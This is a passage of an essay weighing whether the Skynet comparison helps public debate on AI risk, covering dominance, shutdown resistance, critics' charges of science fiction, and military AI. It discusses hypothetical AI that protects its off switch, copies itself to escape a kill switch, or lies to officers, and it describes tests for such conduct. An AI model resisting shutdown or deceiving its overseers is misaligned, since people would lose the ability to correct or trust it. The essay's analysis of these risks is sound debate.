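There is little evidence about whether the Skynet comparison persuades people. skluug cites the philosopher Toby Ord's account of asteroids. A comet hit Jupiter, two popular asteroid films followed, and around the same time the effort to find dangerous asteroids won lasting support from both American parties. But Ord isn't optimistic about repeating that success with other risks. Asteroids were also an easier case, because astronomers had just watched a collision and nobody made money from asteroids. In the survey experiment on killer robots, reminding people of films hardly changed their opinions, but the questions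 were about autonomous weapons, not AI takeover. A better test would give randomly chosen people the same warning about AI, with or without a mention of Skynet, and ask them a month later what they thought governments should do.

Opponents can also use the Skynet image, because it makes a warning about AI easy to dismiss as science fiction. Someone who has just compared his own fears to *The Terminator* will find it hard to object.

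### Would an AI want to dominate anyone?

Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator* rejects the part of the films that skluug considers most accurate. It argues that people confuse intelligence, which is only the ability to pursue a goal, with the drive to dominate because the two went together in our evolution, when primates used their intelligence to gain status and mates. Animals want to survive because natural selection favoured those that did, and AI systems never went through natural selection. The article concludes that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence, since female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in close groups without clear hierarchies, while males fight for dominance when there are mates to win.

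That is a good reply to anyone who thinks a clever machine will automatically want power, but it doesn't answer the argument about the AI that prevents power cuts. That AI protects its off switch without any survival instinct. *Don't Fear the Terminator* describes the attack on the crew by HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), as an act of self-preservation, while skluug points out that HAL thinks being shut down would endanger the mission. An AI that resists shutdown to protect its mission needs a goal, but no urge to dominate.

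The next disagreement is over whether people can reliably choose an AI's goals. *Don't Fear the Terminator* assumes that intelligence will serve "whatever goals we set for it", and offers Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction. Yglesias quotes a reply that an AI following this law strictly would have to interfere constantly to prevent tiny risks of tiny harms. If its designers wanted it to follow the law loosely, they would have to do the hard part, which is to build in the human judgement about when the law applies.

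Neither side can settle this from first principles. If developers learn to give AI systems the goals they intend, the article's reassurance will be correct, though not for the reason it gives. Even then, armies of superintelligent robots might fight a third world war under human command, a possibility the article accepts.

### Is the danger science fiction?

Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, told Fox News in September 2026 that predictions of AI destroying humanity have "no rooting in a technical reality". He called the people who believe them a "doomsday cult" that had been making such prophecies since the early 2000s, before AI was "a thing". Townhall's *Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar Says AI Doomerism Is Silicon Valley’s Science-Fiction Fantasy* (2026) added the comparison to science fiction and warned lawmakers against basing regulation on it.

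The age of a prediction doesn't count against it. Willis Ware warned about break-ins to military computers in 1967, long before teenagers had modems. Sankar is right that the early warnings had to rely on theory because the systems they described couldn't yet be studied. But people can now begin to check the theory's claims against real systems.

Each side also accuses the other of having commercial motives. Palantir sells AI to armed forces and would lose business if governments became nervous about it. The linguist Emily Bender made the opposite charge in The Atlantic's *AI Doomerism Is a Decoy* (2023), saying that talk of extinction "makes the product seem more powerful". Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* adds that AI companies have taken advantage of a long history of stories about intelligent machines, so audiences react with awe when they should be asking questions.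 These motives are good reasons to look for independent evidence, but they aren't evidence of whether an AI would resist being switched off. Some of those giving warnings also have little to gain from them, including Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over the danger.

Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, has a more serious objection. She told Scripps News that scientific claims must be falsifiable, meaning that evidence could show they are wrong, or they become like religious arguments. Eric Xing, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, calls it "handwaving" to appeal to an intelligence that nobody can understand. He wants policymakers to insist on a chain of physical evidence for each step.

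The best-known recent prediction would be hard to test. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, puts the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%. If everyone is alive in 2036, that won't refute him, since he presumably gave survival a nearly 90% chance. Someone who initially thought a 10% risk and no risk were equally likely should still give the 10% theory a 47% chance if everyone survives the decade. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who has given a figure of 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess".

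Soares replies that the details don't matter, because a self-improving AI would find methods that people can't imagine. He is partly right, since a novice can be sure of losing to a chess champion without being able to predict a single move. But the novice's confidence comes from thousands of games that champions have won against novices, and there is no record of superintelligences defeating civilisations. Soares's argument also doesn't help governments decide what to protect. Thomas Larsen, one of his allies, has tried to provide the missing detail with scenarios such as *AI 2027*, which critics can at least challenge step by step.

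Khlaaf's standard is easier to meet for individual parts of the argument than for the whole. Researchers can test each new model to see whether it hides its actions, makes long plans or interferes with its own shutdown. If much more capable systems reliably accepted shutdown, even when it kept them from reaching their goal and they had no sign of being tested, the fear of a real Skynet would lose much of its support. If systems resisted shutdown more as they became more capable, Sankar would have to explain why that wasn't a technical reality.

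### Does Skynet draw attention away from military AI?

In his article on the Chinese ship, Biddle complains that the technology industry, politicians and the press are asking whether rogue AI will end humanity, while few people ask this about the Department of Defense. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, made a similar complaint before the incident, telling The Atlantic in 2023 that a "ghost story" was hijacking attention from the problems that regulation needed to solve. The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* (2026) argues that talk about what AI might decide to do draws attention away from its makers' responsibility for what they are choosing to do with it now.

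Fear of one danger doesn't always take attention away from others, and it can bring in people who then learn about them. *The Other AIs* itself welcomes that the alarm has more lawmakers talking seriously about regulation. Kellman and Bahr begin with Skynet and go on to Israel's use of Lavender, an AI system that ranks people from 0 to 100 by how likely they are to be militants. The film seems to have led those reporters towards military AI.

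A legislature has time to pass only a few laws, and a bill aimed at one danger may do nothing about another. Biddle's list of responses to the summer's break-ins includes a bill to require an emergency "kill switch" for AI systems and Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to halt AI development. A kill switch wouldn't have helped with the ship, because nobody knew there was anything to switch off. It might not help much with a superintelligence either, if the AI had already copied itself elsewhere or if it responded to the shutdown attempt by starting a war, as Skynet does in *Terminator 2*.

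The films are more useful on some safeguards than on others, but they make an excellent case for keeping machines away from launch decisions. Officers and voters both understood the phrase "Terminator conundrum" when General Paul Selva, then the second-highest officer in the American military, used it in 2016 for the problem of machines that can make and carry out life-or-death decisions before people have agreed on the rules.

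The films also portray the politics of stopping AI well, as Yglesias argues. Sarah Connor tries to prevent the war by destroying the research behind Skynet, but in the third film we learn that she only delayed it. The American military still wants such a system, partly because its rivals might build one. Yglesias concludes that neither sabotage nor a ban by one country would be enough, and that somebody has to work out how to make a very capable AI safe before anyone builds it. He is perhaps too quick to give up on bans, since countries can also make agreements with each other, but his plan is better than the sabotage in the films.

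Skynet is least helpful for understanding the two routes to war in which a person gives the order. It doesn't forge a warning, spend months winning a president's trust, or make an innocent mistake about a ship's cargo. Someone who thinks only of Skynet might feel safe if a human had the final say, but human officers sent a boarding party towards that ship on the basis of a false report. Thorne recommends labelling everything an AI produces and checking it against independent sources before anyone acts on it. That would have caught the false report. It would also hinder an AI that was lying on purpose, unless the AI had corrupted the other sources too.
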